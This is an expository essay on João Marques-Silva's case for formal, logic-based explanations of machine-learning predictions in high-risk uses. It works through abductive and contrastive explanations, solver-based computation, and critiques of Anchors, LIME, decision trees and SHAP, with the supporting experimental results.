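# João Marques-Silva's Case for Formal Explanations in High-Risk AI

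## The claim and what a formal explanation is

Explainable AI (XAI) methods are meant to help people understand why an AI model gave a particular output, such as why a bank's model turned down a loan. In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, the computer scientists João Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev (2022) concluded that "the only viable alternative" in high-risk situations is formal XAI, which defines an explanation in logic and computes it with a guarantee of correctness. They called the use of the better-known methods in such settings untenable. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) follows European Union documents on what counts as high-risk. His examples include credit scoring, law enforcement and running critical infrastructure.

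Marques-Silva worked on logic solvers before he worked on explanations. He completed his doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1995, according to his curriculum vitae (Marques-Silva, 2023), and developed a solver called GRASP while working on it, according to the encyclopedia entry *João Marques Silva*. GRASP solves Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. His work on SAT solvers earned him the Computer-Aided Verification Award in 2009. He has worked on XAI since 2019 and is now, according to his speaker biography for the 2026 SAT conference, a research professor of ICREA, a Catalan research institution, at the University of Lleida. This background matters to his argument because he finds explanations by putting a series of yes-or-no questions to a solver of this kind.

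Most of his criticism falls on three tools. LIME samples the model's behaviour around one input and fits a simpler model to it, often a linear one, whose weights serve as the explanation. SHAP scores each feature by estimating its Shapley value, a measure from 1950s game theory of how much each player contributes to a team's result. Anchors also samples, but it returns a rule, which is a few features whose values are supposed to be enough to determine the prediction. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which score every feature, while Anchors is a feature selection method, which picks out a set of features. All three are model-agnostic, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs.

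Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use a made-up story to illustrate what can go wrong. Clive learns from his bank's AI that it declined his loan because he is aged 30 to 45 and earns between 50,000 and 70,000. The same bank has just approved a loan for his friend Bessie, and the AI gave her exactly the same reasons. Since Bessie got her loan, age and income in those ranges cannot be enough for a refusal, so they do not explain why the model treated Clive differently.

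### The argument in four premises

The case runs through many papers and talks. The version below is a reconstruction, and the numbering and wording are not his.

1. High-risk uses of AI need explanations that carry a guarantee of correctness.
2. The usual methods (LIME, SHAP, Anchors and "interpretable" models such as decision trees) give no such guarantee.
3. Formal explanations do give it.
4. Automated reasoners can compute formal explanations for the models people use.

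From these it follows that formal XAI is the only acceptable choice where the risk is high.

Marques-Silva (2024) states premise 1 on a slide in *Logic-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a summer-school course: "Correctness of explanations is paramount!" He gives trust, debugging and the prevention of accidents as reasons, and describes high-risk and safety-critical uses as the main motivation for his work since 2019. Marques-Silva (2026) takes the same position on "high-stakes uses" in *Trustable Explainable AI*, an invited talk from July of that year. This premise is a judgement about what people need, so no theorem can settle it. The reasons for it are also not equally strong. An engineer who is debugging a system can use a hint that is usually right, but a rejected applicant gets one explanation and cannot tell whether it is wrong.

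Under premise 2, only formal XAI gives the guarantee, so the premise fails if any of the usual methods gives it too. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) argues against three "myths": that some models are interpretable by nature, that model-agnostic tools find features that suffice for a prediction, and that Shapley values measure a feature's importance. The argument against the first myth is weaker than the other two when applied to decision trees, because Marques-Silva's main complaint about trees is that their explanations are redundant, and he concedes that redundant explanations are not incorrect. Premise 2 therefore covers trees only if the guarantee in premise 1 requires explanations to be free of superfluous features as well as true.

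Premise 3 is close to true by definition if the translation of the model into logic is faithful and the software works correctly. In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva pointed out that the guarantees matter only if someone has checked the explainer itself for bugs, and that his own group had found bugs in a publicly available explainer. Premise 4 is an empirical question whose answer depends on the type of model, and large neural networks are the hard case.

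### Sufficient sets and abductive explanations

A small classifier illustrates the guarantee. It has four features, x₁ to x₄, each either 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, it outputs the value of x₃. If x₁ = 0, it outputs 1 when at least one of x₂ and x₄ is 1, and 0 otherwise. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, a talk at a conference on knowledge representation, Marques-Silva (2026) drew the classifier as a decision tree and set out to explain its output for the input (0,0,1,1). Since x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1, the classifier outputs 1.

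A model has a set of features F = {1, …, m}. Its feature space 𝔽 is the set of all combinations of values these features can take, which has 16 points in the example. The classifier is a function κ that assigns a class to every point of 𝔽. An instance is a pair (v, c), where v is one input and c = κ(v) is the prediction for it.

A set of features X is sufficient if holding those features at their values in v fixes the prediction, whatever values the other features take:

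∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c

His papers call such a set a weak abductive explanation. The set of all features is always sufficient, though useless as an explanation. In the example, {1,2,4} is also sufficient, and a person would read it off the tree, because the path that this input follows tests x₁, then x₂, then x₄. But feature 2 is unnecessary, because the classifier predicts 1 at all four points of the feature space where x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1.

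An abductive explanation (AXp) is a sufficient set with nothing to spare:

X is sufficient, and no proper subset of X is sufficient

The instance has two AXps, {1,4} and {3,4}. The second is sufficient because, if x₃ and x₄ are both 1, the classifier outputs 1 through x₃ when x₁ = 1 and through x₄ when x₁ = 0. Each AXp completely answers the question "why this prediction?", and the definition gives no reason to prefer one over the other. An AXp takes its values from a single instance, but the rule it expresses holds over the whole feature space. LIME, by contrast, aims to be accurate only near the instance and doesn't state exactly how near.

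The name comes from abduction, the search for hypotheses that would explain an observation. Here the observation is the prediction, the background theory is the model, and the hypotheses are statements of the form "feature i has the value vᵢ".

Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche published the idea first, proposing "PI-explanations" in mid-2018, a few months before Marques-Silva and his co-authors introduced AXps in early 2019. Shih, Choi and Darwiche compiled each two-class classifier into a special logical form, while Marques-Silva's team allowed any number of classes and used general-purpose solvers. In his 2026 talk at the SAT conference, Marques-Silva described the two definitions as independent and equivalent. His 2022 tutorial also traces the field to two research teams, but on a slide in his 2024 course he credits his own team with creating it.

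### Contrastive explanations and relevant features

People often want to know what would have led to a different result. A contrastive explanation (CXp) answers the question "why not another prediction?". It is a set of features Y for which some change of values, with everything outside Y left alone, alters the prediction:

∃x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ Y) and κ(x) ≠ c

As with AXps, no proper subset of Y may have the same property. In the example, {4} is a CXp because changing x₄ to 0 gives the point (0,0,1,0), where the classifier outputs 0. The set {1,3} is also a CXp, because changing both x₁ and x₃ makes the output 0, but changing either alone leaves it at 1. If only x₁ changes, the classifier outputs x₃, which is still 1, and changing x₃ has no effect while x₁ is 0. "Smallest" means smallest by inclusion, so {1,3} qualifies even though {4} has fewer members.

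A feature is relevant to an instance if it occurs in at least one AXp. Writing A for the set of all AXps of the instance:

feature i is relevant if i ∈ X for some X ∈ A, and irrelevant otherwise

Features 1, 3 and 4 are relevant here, and feature 2 is irrelevant. Feature 4 is also necessary, as Marques-Silva's paper on myths defines the term, because it occurs in every AXp.

A feature's relevance depends on the instance, so it can differ between predictions by the same classifier. At the input (0,1,1,0), the classifier again predicts 1, but changing x₂ alone flips the output, so feature 2 is relevant there. At (0,0,1,1) feature 2 is irrelevant, although x₂ would decide the output if x₄ became 0 and x₁ stayed at 0. The definition leaves out this influence because no irreducible reason for the prediction at (0,0,1,1) includes feature 2. Much of Marques-Silva's disagreement with SHAP is about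 whether a feature that is irrelevant in this sense is also unimportant.

### How the two kinds of explanation fit together

AXps and CXps determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would break this property. Every AXp is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, and every CXp is a minimal hitting set of the AXps.

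In the example, the CXps are {4} and {1,3}. A set that hits both must contain 4 and at least one of 1 and 3, so the minimal choices are {1,4} and {3,4}, which are exactly the AXps. Conversely, a set that hits both AXps must contain either 4 or both 1 and 3, so the minimal choices are the CXps {4} and {1,3}.

To prove the first half, suppose a sufficient set X missed some CXp Y entirely. Then one could alter the prediction by changing only features in Y, with every feature in X held at its value, which contradicts the sufficiency of X. Now suppose a set X hits every CXp but is not sufficient. Then some point agrees with v on all of X but has a different prediction. The features on which that point differs from v are enough to alter the prediction, so they contain a CXp that X misses, which contradicts the assumption. So the sufficient sets are exactly the sets that hit every CXp, and the smallest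 by inclusion are the AXps. The proof of the second half is the same, with the roles of AXps and CXps exchanged.

The result builds on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which concerns finding the faulty components of a system whose behaviour contradicts its description. A program that has found some explanations of one kind can use them to look for the other kind, and so work through all of them. The result also implies that a feature occurs in some AXp if and only if it occurs in some CXp, so whether a feature is relevant doesn't depend on which kind of explanation is used. In the example, features 1, 3 and 4 are the ones that occur in each kind.

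### Computing an explanation by deletion

To find one AXp, a program must be able to check whether a given set of features is sufficient. The number of points in the feature space grows exponentially with the number of features, so instead of trying every point, Marques-Silva's method uses an automated reasoner, such as a SAT solver, which decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. The constraints describe the model, fix the features in the candidate set to their values in the instance, and require a prediction other than c. If the reasoner finds that no solution exists, it has proved that the set is sufficient. Any solution is a counterexample, an input that matches the instance on the candidate set but gets a different prediction.

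For the four-feature classifier, the description of the model is one formula for the output y:

y ↔ (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₄))

Models that are not already in logical form take more work to encode. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev encode a neural network with a single unit, which computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The network predicts 1 if the output is positive. They write the sum as t − s, require t and s to be nonnegative, and add a 0/1 variable that forces at least one of them to be zero, so t equals the unit's output. The constraints are linear except for this either-or choice, and mixed integer linear programming solvers can solve such problems exactly.

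The deletion algorithm then starts with all features fixed at their values in the instance and goes through them one at a time. It frees a feature and asks the reasoner whether the prediction can now change. If it can, the algorithm fixes the feature again and keeps it. If it cannot, the feature stays free for good. For the instance (0,0,1,1), in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the run looks like this:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Can the prediction change? | Decision |
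|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | No | Drop 1 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | No | Drop 2 |
| 3 | 4 | Yes, at (1,0,0,1) | Keep 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Yes, at (0,0,1,0) | Keep 4 |

The result is {3,4}. In the second row, putting x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 into the formula leaves "x₁ or not x₁", which is always true, so no values of the other features can give an output of 0. Trying the features in the opposite order gives {1,4} instead. The explanation a person sees therefore depends on the order in which the program tries the features, unless someone asks for all the explanations.

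The result is sufficient because the starting set is sufficient and the algorithm drops a feature only after the reasoner has confirmed that the remaining set is still sufficient. The result also contains no redundant features, even though the algorithm tests each feature only once and tests the early ones while many others are still fixed. Suppose it keeps feature i because freeing it would allow the prediction to change. Freeing more features later never removes a possible change, so feature i is still indispensable at the end. This property, called monotonicity, is also why the method needs so few queries. With 20 features there are more than a million subsets, but the deletion algorithm queries the reasoner 20 times.

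The same loop finds a CXp if one reverses the test. It starts with every feature free, fixes them one by one, and leaves a feature fixed if the prediction can still change. It returns {4} if it tries the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and {1,3} if it tries feature 4 first. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the procedure to 1991 work on linear programs without a solution, and mention that some authors find it implicit in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* of 1843.

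### What an AXp leaves unsaid

An AXp is a true statement about the function κ, but it doesn't show whether κ is a good classifier. If the right answer at (0,0,1,1) were 0, {3,4} would still correctly explain why the classifier output 1. In his paper on myths, Marques-Silva distinguishes between models being brittle, biased and inscrutable, and says that XAI addresses the last of these faults.

To help assess fairness, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev suggest asking whether gender is relevant to a declined loan, meaning that it occurs in at least one explanation of the decision. If it does, the refusal has an irreducible reason that includes the applicant's gender. The test can miss gender's influence through a proxy, such as occupation, because the logic does not represent what the features mean.

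An AXp is a claim about the model, not a causal claim about the world. If income and postcode form an AXp for a refusal, the model refuses everyone with that income and that postcode. Reasoning about the model can't establish whether living there makes anyone less likely to repay, because that depends on facts about borrowers.

The definition also covers every point of the feature space, including combinations that never occur. Suppose that in practice no input has x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0. Then x₄ = 1 alone would guarantee the prediction, and {1,4} and {3,4} would each contain a feature needed only to rule out inputs that never occur. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list this among the open problems of formal XAI, and they point to a remedy, which is to add constraints that describe which inputs are possible. The guarantee then depends on someone supplying correct constraints.

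## Whether Anchors and interpretable models explain predictions

In the loan story, Clive and Bessie got the same reasons for opposite decisions, so those reasons are not a sufficient set.

This cannot happen with AXps. Suppose the model refuses one applicant and approves another, and no feature has different values in their two AXps. Then some input has all the values in both AXps, and the model would have to both refuse and approve it. So at least one feature must have different values in the two AXps.

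Anchors is the feature selection tool that Marques-Silva tests against this standard. Its inventors, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, described an anchor in 2018 as a rule under which "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". Marques-Silva reads this literally, as a claim that the anchor's features are a sufficient set, which an automated reasoner can check.

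### Checking anchors with a solver

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva ran this check on boosted trees, models that add up scores from many small decision trees. They trained one model on each of five datasets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of three, and generated an Anchors and a LIME explanation for every distinct instance.

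They then translated each model into constraints. For every path through a tree, a constraint requires the tree to contribute the score at the end of that path if the path's conditions hold. Other constraints add up the scores for each class, and the class with the highest total is the prediction. They fixed the explanation's features at their values and used the solver Z3 to search for an input with a different prediction.

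One such counterexample comes from a small model that classifies animals. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the explanation from Anchors is that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins (the dataset records pit vipers as toothless). A toad in the same dataset also fits this description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The toad has no tail, which raises its amphibian score, and the anchor doesn't include tails. To repair the explanation, the team computed a sufficient set of six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

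The results for the five larger models were as follows:

| Dataset and prediction | Distinct instances | Anchors: explanations with a counterexample | LIME: explanations with a counterexample | Mean features in an anchor | Mean features in a minimal sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club (bad loan) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
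| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit (bad risk) | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The LIME figures are weaker evidence, because LIME assigns weights and isn't meant to return a sufficient set. The experimenters had to set the number of features it picked. The figures for Anchors largely follow the lengths in the last two columns. On the German credit data, anchors had about two features, while a minimal sufficient set had nine. On the Lending Club data, one or two features usually determine the prediction, and Anchors usually found them.

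Marques-Silva and Ignatiev later wrote that researchers had observed situations like Clive and Bessie's with "a frequency of up to 99.7%". That figure is actually the share of instances in the German credit data (997 of 1,000) for which Z3 found at least one input that fits the anchor but gets the opposite prediction. This input can lie anywhere in the feature space and need not resemble a real applicant, and the test did not check whether Anchors would explain it in the same way. The figure is also the highest of the five. The Lending Club data, which also concern loans, gave 3.0%.

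A single counterexample doesn't show how often an explanation goes wrong. Another 2019 study, led by Nina Narodytska, addressed this by counting the solutions to the constraints instead of stopping at the first. Marques-Silva's paper on myths reports that the study found a "significant" likelihood of a wrong prediction, but gives no number.

### The guarantee that Anchors does give

Anchors comes with a guarantee of its own, but it is a statistical one. The precision of a rule r for an input x is the probability that another input z that fits the rule gets the same prediction from the model f:

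Precision(r) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn at random from the inputs that fit r

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early account of the method, explains that a program cannot compute a rule's precision exactly for an arbitrary model, so it estimates the precision from samples. As *MAnchors* (2025) states it, the guarantee is that the precision reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The default threshold is 95%. Anchors looks for the qualifying rule that covers the most inputs.

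A counterexample does not violate this guarantee. An anchor with two of the 21 features in the German credit data leaves 19 free. Even if each had only two possible values, 524,288 inputs would fit the rule. If all were equally likely, the rule could have 26,000 exceptions and still be more than 95% precise, but a single exception would make it fail the solver's check. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) uses "sufficient" in this weaker sense, defining local sufficiency in a way that makes it equivalent to an anchor's precision.

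The guarantee also makes the loan story less likely than it looks. If the model refuses at least 95% of applicants with a certain age and income, it approves at most 5% of them. The same two features therefore can't be a 95% anchor for both Clive's refusal and Bessie's approval, unless the sampling misled the program or the program sampled differently for each of them, which it may do because the distribution in *MAnchors* depends on the input. The guarantee still allows a milder version, in which the bank gives Clive these reasons but approves someone of the same age and income for different reasons.

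The 2019 results refute the claim that the other features "do not matter", and on four of the five datasets they refute it for most instances. But they don't show that anchors are wrong about most of the people a bank deals with. The test treated every combination of feature values as possible, and Marques-Silva partly concedes the point by noting that later work, which took account of which combinations occur, reported less negative results on average.

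Anchors can also miss its own precision target, which is more damaging. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) tested Anchors on decision trees at its default threshold and measured the precision of the rules it returned. Anchors failed to give precise and succinct explanations, whether the inputs were drawn from the data or uniformly. It often listed features that the tree had not tested for the input in question.

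The guarantee also depends on where the samples come from. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that the training data may be unavailable once a model is in use, and that real inputs may come to differ from that data. A precision of 95% among last year's applicants is weak evidence about a new applicant if the population has changed. Anchors is therefore not enough for someone who needs a reason without exceptions, and this part of premise 2 holds. Someone who can accept a known error rate has less cause to reject Anchors, provided that the rate is correct.

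### Rudin's alternative and a tree from her own tool

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, drew a different conclusion from the faults of such explanations. In a well-known 2019 paper, she argued that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be the black box again, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, is its own explanation. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate.

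Her objection doesn't apply to an AXp, which is exactly true of one prediction without reproducing the whole model. Marques-Silva argues that her alternative, interpretable models, needs explaining too. He and Ignatiev illustrate this with a second story, about a bank manager called Mrs. Long, whose new interpretable AI gives customers needlessly long reasons.

One of his main examples is a tree made with OSDT, a tool that Rudin developed with Xiyang Hu and Margo Seltzer to learn small, accurate trees. The data are tic-tac-toe boards. Each feature is 1 if there is an x in a particular square: the centre (x₁), top left (x₂), bottom right (x₃), bottom left (x₄) or top right (x₅). The tree works like this:

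- If x₁ = 1, it outputs 1.
- If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it outputs x₄ ∨ x₅.
- If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, it outputs x₃ ∧ (x₄ ∨ x₅).

For the input (0,0,1,0,1), the path tests all five features and ends in 1, but {3,5} is an AXp. When x₃ and x₅ are both 1, all three cases give 1, so an x in each of the two right-hand corners guarantees a prediction of 1. Neither corner is enough alone, since the tree outputs 0 at (0,0,1,0,0) and (0,0,0,0,1). The path covers one of the 32 points in the feature space, while the AXp covers eight.

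Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found superfluous features on six of the tree's eight paths:

| Features on the path | Output | Features that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 2, 4 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1 | 2, 5 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 3, 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 3, 5 |
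| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1, 4, 5 |

For trees, a program can find these sets faster than by running the general deletion algorithm with a solver. For each path with the opposite output, it lists the features on which that path conflicts with the one being explained. For (0,0,1,0,1), the three such paths give the lists {3}, {5} and {2,5}. As with CXps, a set that contains at least one feature from every list is sufficient, and the only minimal one is {3,5}.

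### How common redundant paths are

For some functions, every decision tree has this problem. Take the function that outputs 1 if any of m features is 1. Whichever feature the tree tests first, a value of 1 settles the output, and a value of 0 leaves the same task with one feature fewer. The longest path that outputs 1 therefore tests m − 1 features that are 0 and then one that is 1. That last feature is an AXp by itself, but the path includes all m features. Izza and colleagues proved that this happens in every tree that computes the function correctly, including the smallest.

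The main figures for trees learned from data come from *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), by Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva. They used 80 public datasets and two tree learners: Interpretable AI (IAI), a commercial tool that they limited to a depth of six, and the older Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), which they ran with pruning. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained superfluous features. The share varied widely between datasets. In the IAI trees, it was 86% for a dataset of car evaluations and zero for one of handwritten digits.

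Marques-Silva and Ignatiev overstate this result when they write that such explanations are "often observed in more than 80% of the paths". The 2020 paper gives results for 60 trees, and more than 80% of the paths are redundant in only three of them. The redundant paths in the IAI trees also usually had only one or two superfluous features. These paths had at most six tests, and on average 17% to 45% of their features were superfluous, depending on the dataset.

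In their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues also examined 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications. Every one had at least one redundant path, so the problem is not limited to a few bad learning algorithms.

### Whether redundancy makes a tree uninterpretable

These results count against Rudin only if interpretability means having short, irreducible explanations. The 2020 paper explicitly adopts that measure while accepting that interpretability has no rigorous definition, and the 2022 paper makes its conclusion conditional on it. A defender of decision trees can reject the measure and value a tree because people can read all of it, notice a strange rule and work out what it will predict for a new case. Removing features from individual explanations doesn't help with any of that. Both papers also acknowledge that a path with redundant features still guarantees the prediction,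 which most of the anchors tested did not.

Marques-Silva replies that if redundancy were acceptable, one could just as well report all the features as the explanation. This shows that an explanation must leave something out, but not that it must leave out every redundant feature. He also argues that people can keep only a small number of concepts in mind. That is a fair point about the largest ITI trees, one of which was 60 levels deep, but most readers can follow a path with six tests.

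A better argument is that superfluous features can mislead. Suppose a loan model tests gender first and then refuses anyone with a low income, man or woman. Every refused woman's path would include her gender, although it made no difference to her refusal. Izza and colleagues similarly argue that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

His case is stronger against decision lists, which people also call interpretable, because the obvious explanation can be false and not just too long. A decision list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the output. In an example from the paper on myths, the first rule outputs 1 if x₁ and x₃ are both 1, and the second outputs 0 if x₂, x₄ and x₆ are all 1. For the input (0,1,0,1,0,1) the second rule applies, so the obvious explanation is {2,4,6}. But this set isn't sufficient, because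 changing x₁ and x₃ to 1 would trigger the first rule. Given the rest of the list, the actual AXps are {3,4,6} and {1,2,4,6}. A careful reader would take the earlier rules into account, but someone who sees only the rule that applied gets a false explanation.

For decision trees, the practical disagreement is small. Removing the superfluous features took an average of 0.06 seconds per IAI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train one. Izza and colleagues themselves suggest that calling trees interpretable is justified because programs can efficiently compute rigorous explanations for them. That is a reason to follow Rudin's advice and use a tree where it is accurate enough, and to shorten its paths before showing them to anyone.

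## Whether SHAP scores measure importance

SHAP gives every feature a number instead of stating a rule, so a solver cannot search for counterexamples as it did for anchors. Marques-Silva tests SHAP by comparing its scores with relevance. He argues that a feature should score zero if and only if it occurs in no AXp. Separately, he argues that the SHAP software estimates the scores badly, but fixing it would not help if the exact scores were misleading.

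### How SHAP scores a feature

The Shapley value starts from a payoff function υ, which states what each group of players in a team would earn without the others. Suppose the players join one at a time in a random order. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that player joins, taken over all possible orders. For m players, the value of player i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [υ(S ∪ {i}) − υ(S)], summed over every set S that leaves out i

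The fraction is the share of orders in which the players in S, and no others, join before player i.

In SHAP the players are features, and a feature "joins" when its value becomes fixed at its value in the instance. The payoff is the model's expected output:

υ(S) = E[κ(x) | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S]

SHAP scores are computed from the model's average output when some features are fixed at the instance's values. This is the average over all inputs when no features are fixed, and the model's output for the instance when all of them are. The scores add up to the difference between these two values. The average depends on how likely each input is, and Marques-Silva's examples treat all points of the feature space as equally likely.

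### A decisive feature with a score of zero

The simplest example in his 2026 talk on feature attribution, which Marques-Silva credits to the doctoral student Olivier Létoffé, is a model with two features that outputs a number. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 1 − 6a when x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2a when x₂ = 1, where a is any number except zero. At the input (1,1), the output is 1. Feature 1 alone fixes it, so {1} is the only AXp and feature 2 is irrelevant. SHAP's payoffs are as follows:

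| Features fixed | Inputs that remain | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 1 − a |
| 1 | (1,0), (1,1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0,1), (1,1) | 1 + a |
| 1 and 2 | (1,1) | 1 |

Two features can join in only two orders. If feature 1 joins first, the payoff goes from 1 − a to 1, a change of a. If it joins after feature 2, the payoff goes from 1 + a to 1, a change of −a. Its score is the average of these changes, which is 0. Feature 2 changes the payoff by 2a if it joins first and by nothing if it joins second, so its score is a. Feature 1 therefore scores zero even though it determines the output, while the irrelevant feature 2 can have a score of any size, since a is arbitrary.

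The score is zero because two effects cancel, and whether they cancel depends on which inputs are assumed to be likely. If x₂ were 1 in three quarters of inputs instead of half, the scores would be −a/2 and a/2. The irrelevant feature's nonzero score depends less on that assumption, because feature 2 never scores zero as long as the two features are independent and all four inputs are possible.

Some of his other examples are easier to dismiss. The talk compares two decision trees that differ only in the names of two classes, which are 4 and 7 in the first tree and 2 and 3 in the second. For the input being explained, {1} is the only AXp in both trees, but feature 1 scores 0 in the first and has the highest score, 0.278, in the second. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) points out that an expected value is ill-defined when classes are only labels. A defender of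 SHAP could agree and say that nobody should average labels. This reply doesn't work against Létoffé's model, whose outputs are real quantities. Marques-Silva also has versions of that model in which the output changes smoothly with the inputs.

It doesn't work against classifiers with two classes either, because the average of 0s and 1s is just the probability of a 1. The four-feature classifier used earlier to define AXps already shows the problem. At (0,0,1,1), its exact SHAP scores are:

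| Feature | In an AXp? | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 2 | No | −0.08 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.13 |
| 4 | Yes, in every one | 0.29 |

Marques-Silva ranks features by the absolute value of their scores. This ranking places the irrelevant feature 2 above the relevant feature 1.

### How often the rankings go wrong

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, checked every Boolean function of four variables. There are 65,536 of them, and each has 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,576 instances. The last row of the table comes from the 2026 talk:

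| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 65,320 (99.67%) | 781,696 features (18.6% of all scores) |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 40,448 (61.72%) | 105,184 instances (10.0%) |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 7,800 (11.90%) | 43,008 (at most 4.1% of instances) |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1,248 (1.90%) | 1,664 instances (0.16%) |

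In his talks, Marques-Silva shows the percentages of functions, which make the problem look more common than it is for a single prediction. A function counts as affected even if the problem occurs at only one of its 16 inputs. Among the functions where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, this happens at an average of 2.6 inputs. The figure of 781,696 is a count of features, not instances, and each instance has four scores. The 43,008 may also be a count of features, so 4.1% is only an upper limit.

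The fourth problem is rare. In one function from the paper, the output is always 1 when x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 0 if exactly one of the other three features differs from its value in (0,0,0,1), and 1 otherwise. At (0,0,0,1), the only AXp is {2,3,4}. Each of those features scores 0.12, while the irrelevant feature 1 scores −0.17, which is larger in magnitude. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) bases its argument on a similar decision tree with four features, and *Communications of the ACM* published an extensively revised version of that paper in 2024. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

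Most Boolean functions don't resemble trained models, so neither 62% nor 10% is an estimate for real use. Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten yes-or-no features. The share of instances in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one ranged from 3.1% to 59.4% across the datasets, and was 31% over all 3,200 instances. In one instance with nine features, the two irrelevant features had the second and third highest scores. These trained models are better evidence than the full enumeration, though they are tiny compared with a bank's credit model.

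### Errors in the tool's estimates

Computing exact SHAP scores is usually too slow, so the SHAP tool estimates them from samples. Huang and Marques-Silva could compare the estimates with exact scores because they converted their trees into a kind of logical circuit for which exact scores can be computed quickly. They gave the tool uniformly sampled inputs so that both calculations made the same assumption about which inputs are likely.

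The tool never reproduced the exact scores. It ranked the features correctly in 113 of the 3,200 instances (3.53%), all from two of the six datasets. It put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order in more than 70% of instances, and more than eight pairs in nearly 30%. With ten features there are 45 pairs.

These numbers are a good reason not to rely on the exact order of features in a SHAP chart. They are a weaker guide to the size of the errors, because a swapped pair counts the same whether the two exact scores are far apart or nearly equal. They also don't show whether the exact scores are useful.

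### Whether SHAP answers a different question

A defender of SHAP could reply that its scores measure a feature's average effect on the expected output, and that nobody designed them to find AXps. If SHAP scores disagree with relevance, that may only mean that the two measure different things.

Feature 2 of the four-feature classifier fits this defence well. Fixing x₂ at 0 lowers the expected output from 0.625 to 0.5, because x₂ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whenever x₁ = 0. The negative score correctly reflects that x₂ = 0 makes an output of 1 less likely. Someone auditing the model might well want to know that its output generally depends on x₂, which the AXps at (0,0,1,1) don't show.

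Marques-Silva and Huang address this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). They write that it would "mystify" them if SHAP scores had some meaning that did not mislead human decision-makers. They add that their examples disprove the interpretations people have actually offered. Their main target is a 2010 paper in which Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko introduced the method in roughly its present form and promised that the scores would reflect "any effect the features might have" on a classifier's output.

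They are right about that promise. In Létoffé's model, feature 1 has a large effect on the output but a score of zero, which is clear without accepting anything about AXps. The same 2010 paper also states that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. The examples are weaker evidence against this claim, because whether they contradict it depends on what "influence" means. Shapley's axiom guarantees a zero only for features that never change the payoff, and the irrelevant features in these examples do change SHAP's payoff. They lack influence only if influence means helping to guarantee the prediction.

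A SHAP score has an exact meaning, as an average change in the expected output, so the claim that no harmless meaning exists is also too strong. The danger is that people will misread it. A rejected applicant who sees a high score for income will probably conclude that income caused the rejection, or that more income would help, and neither follows. Huang and Marques-Silva tested only functions, so their work doesn't show how often people make this mistake.

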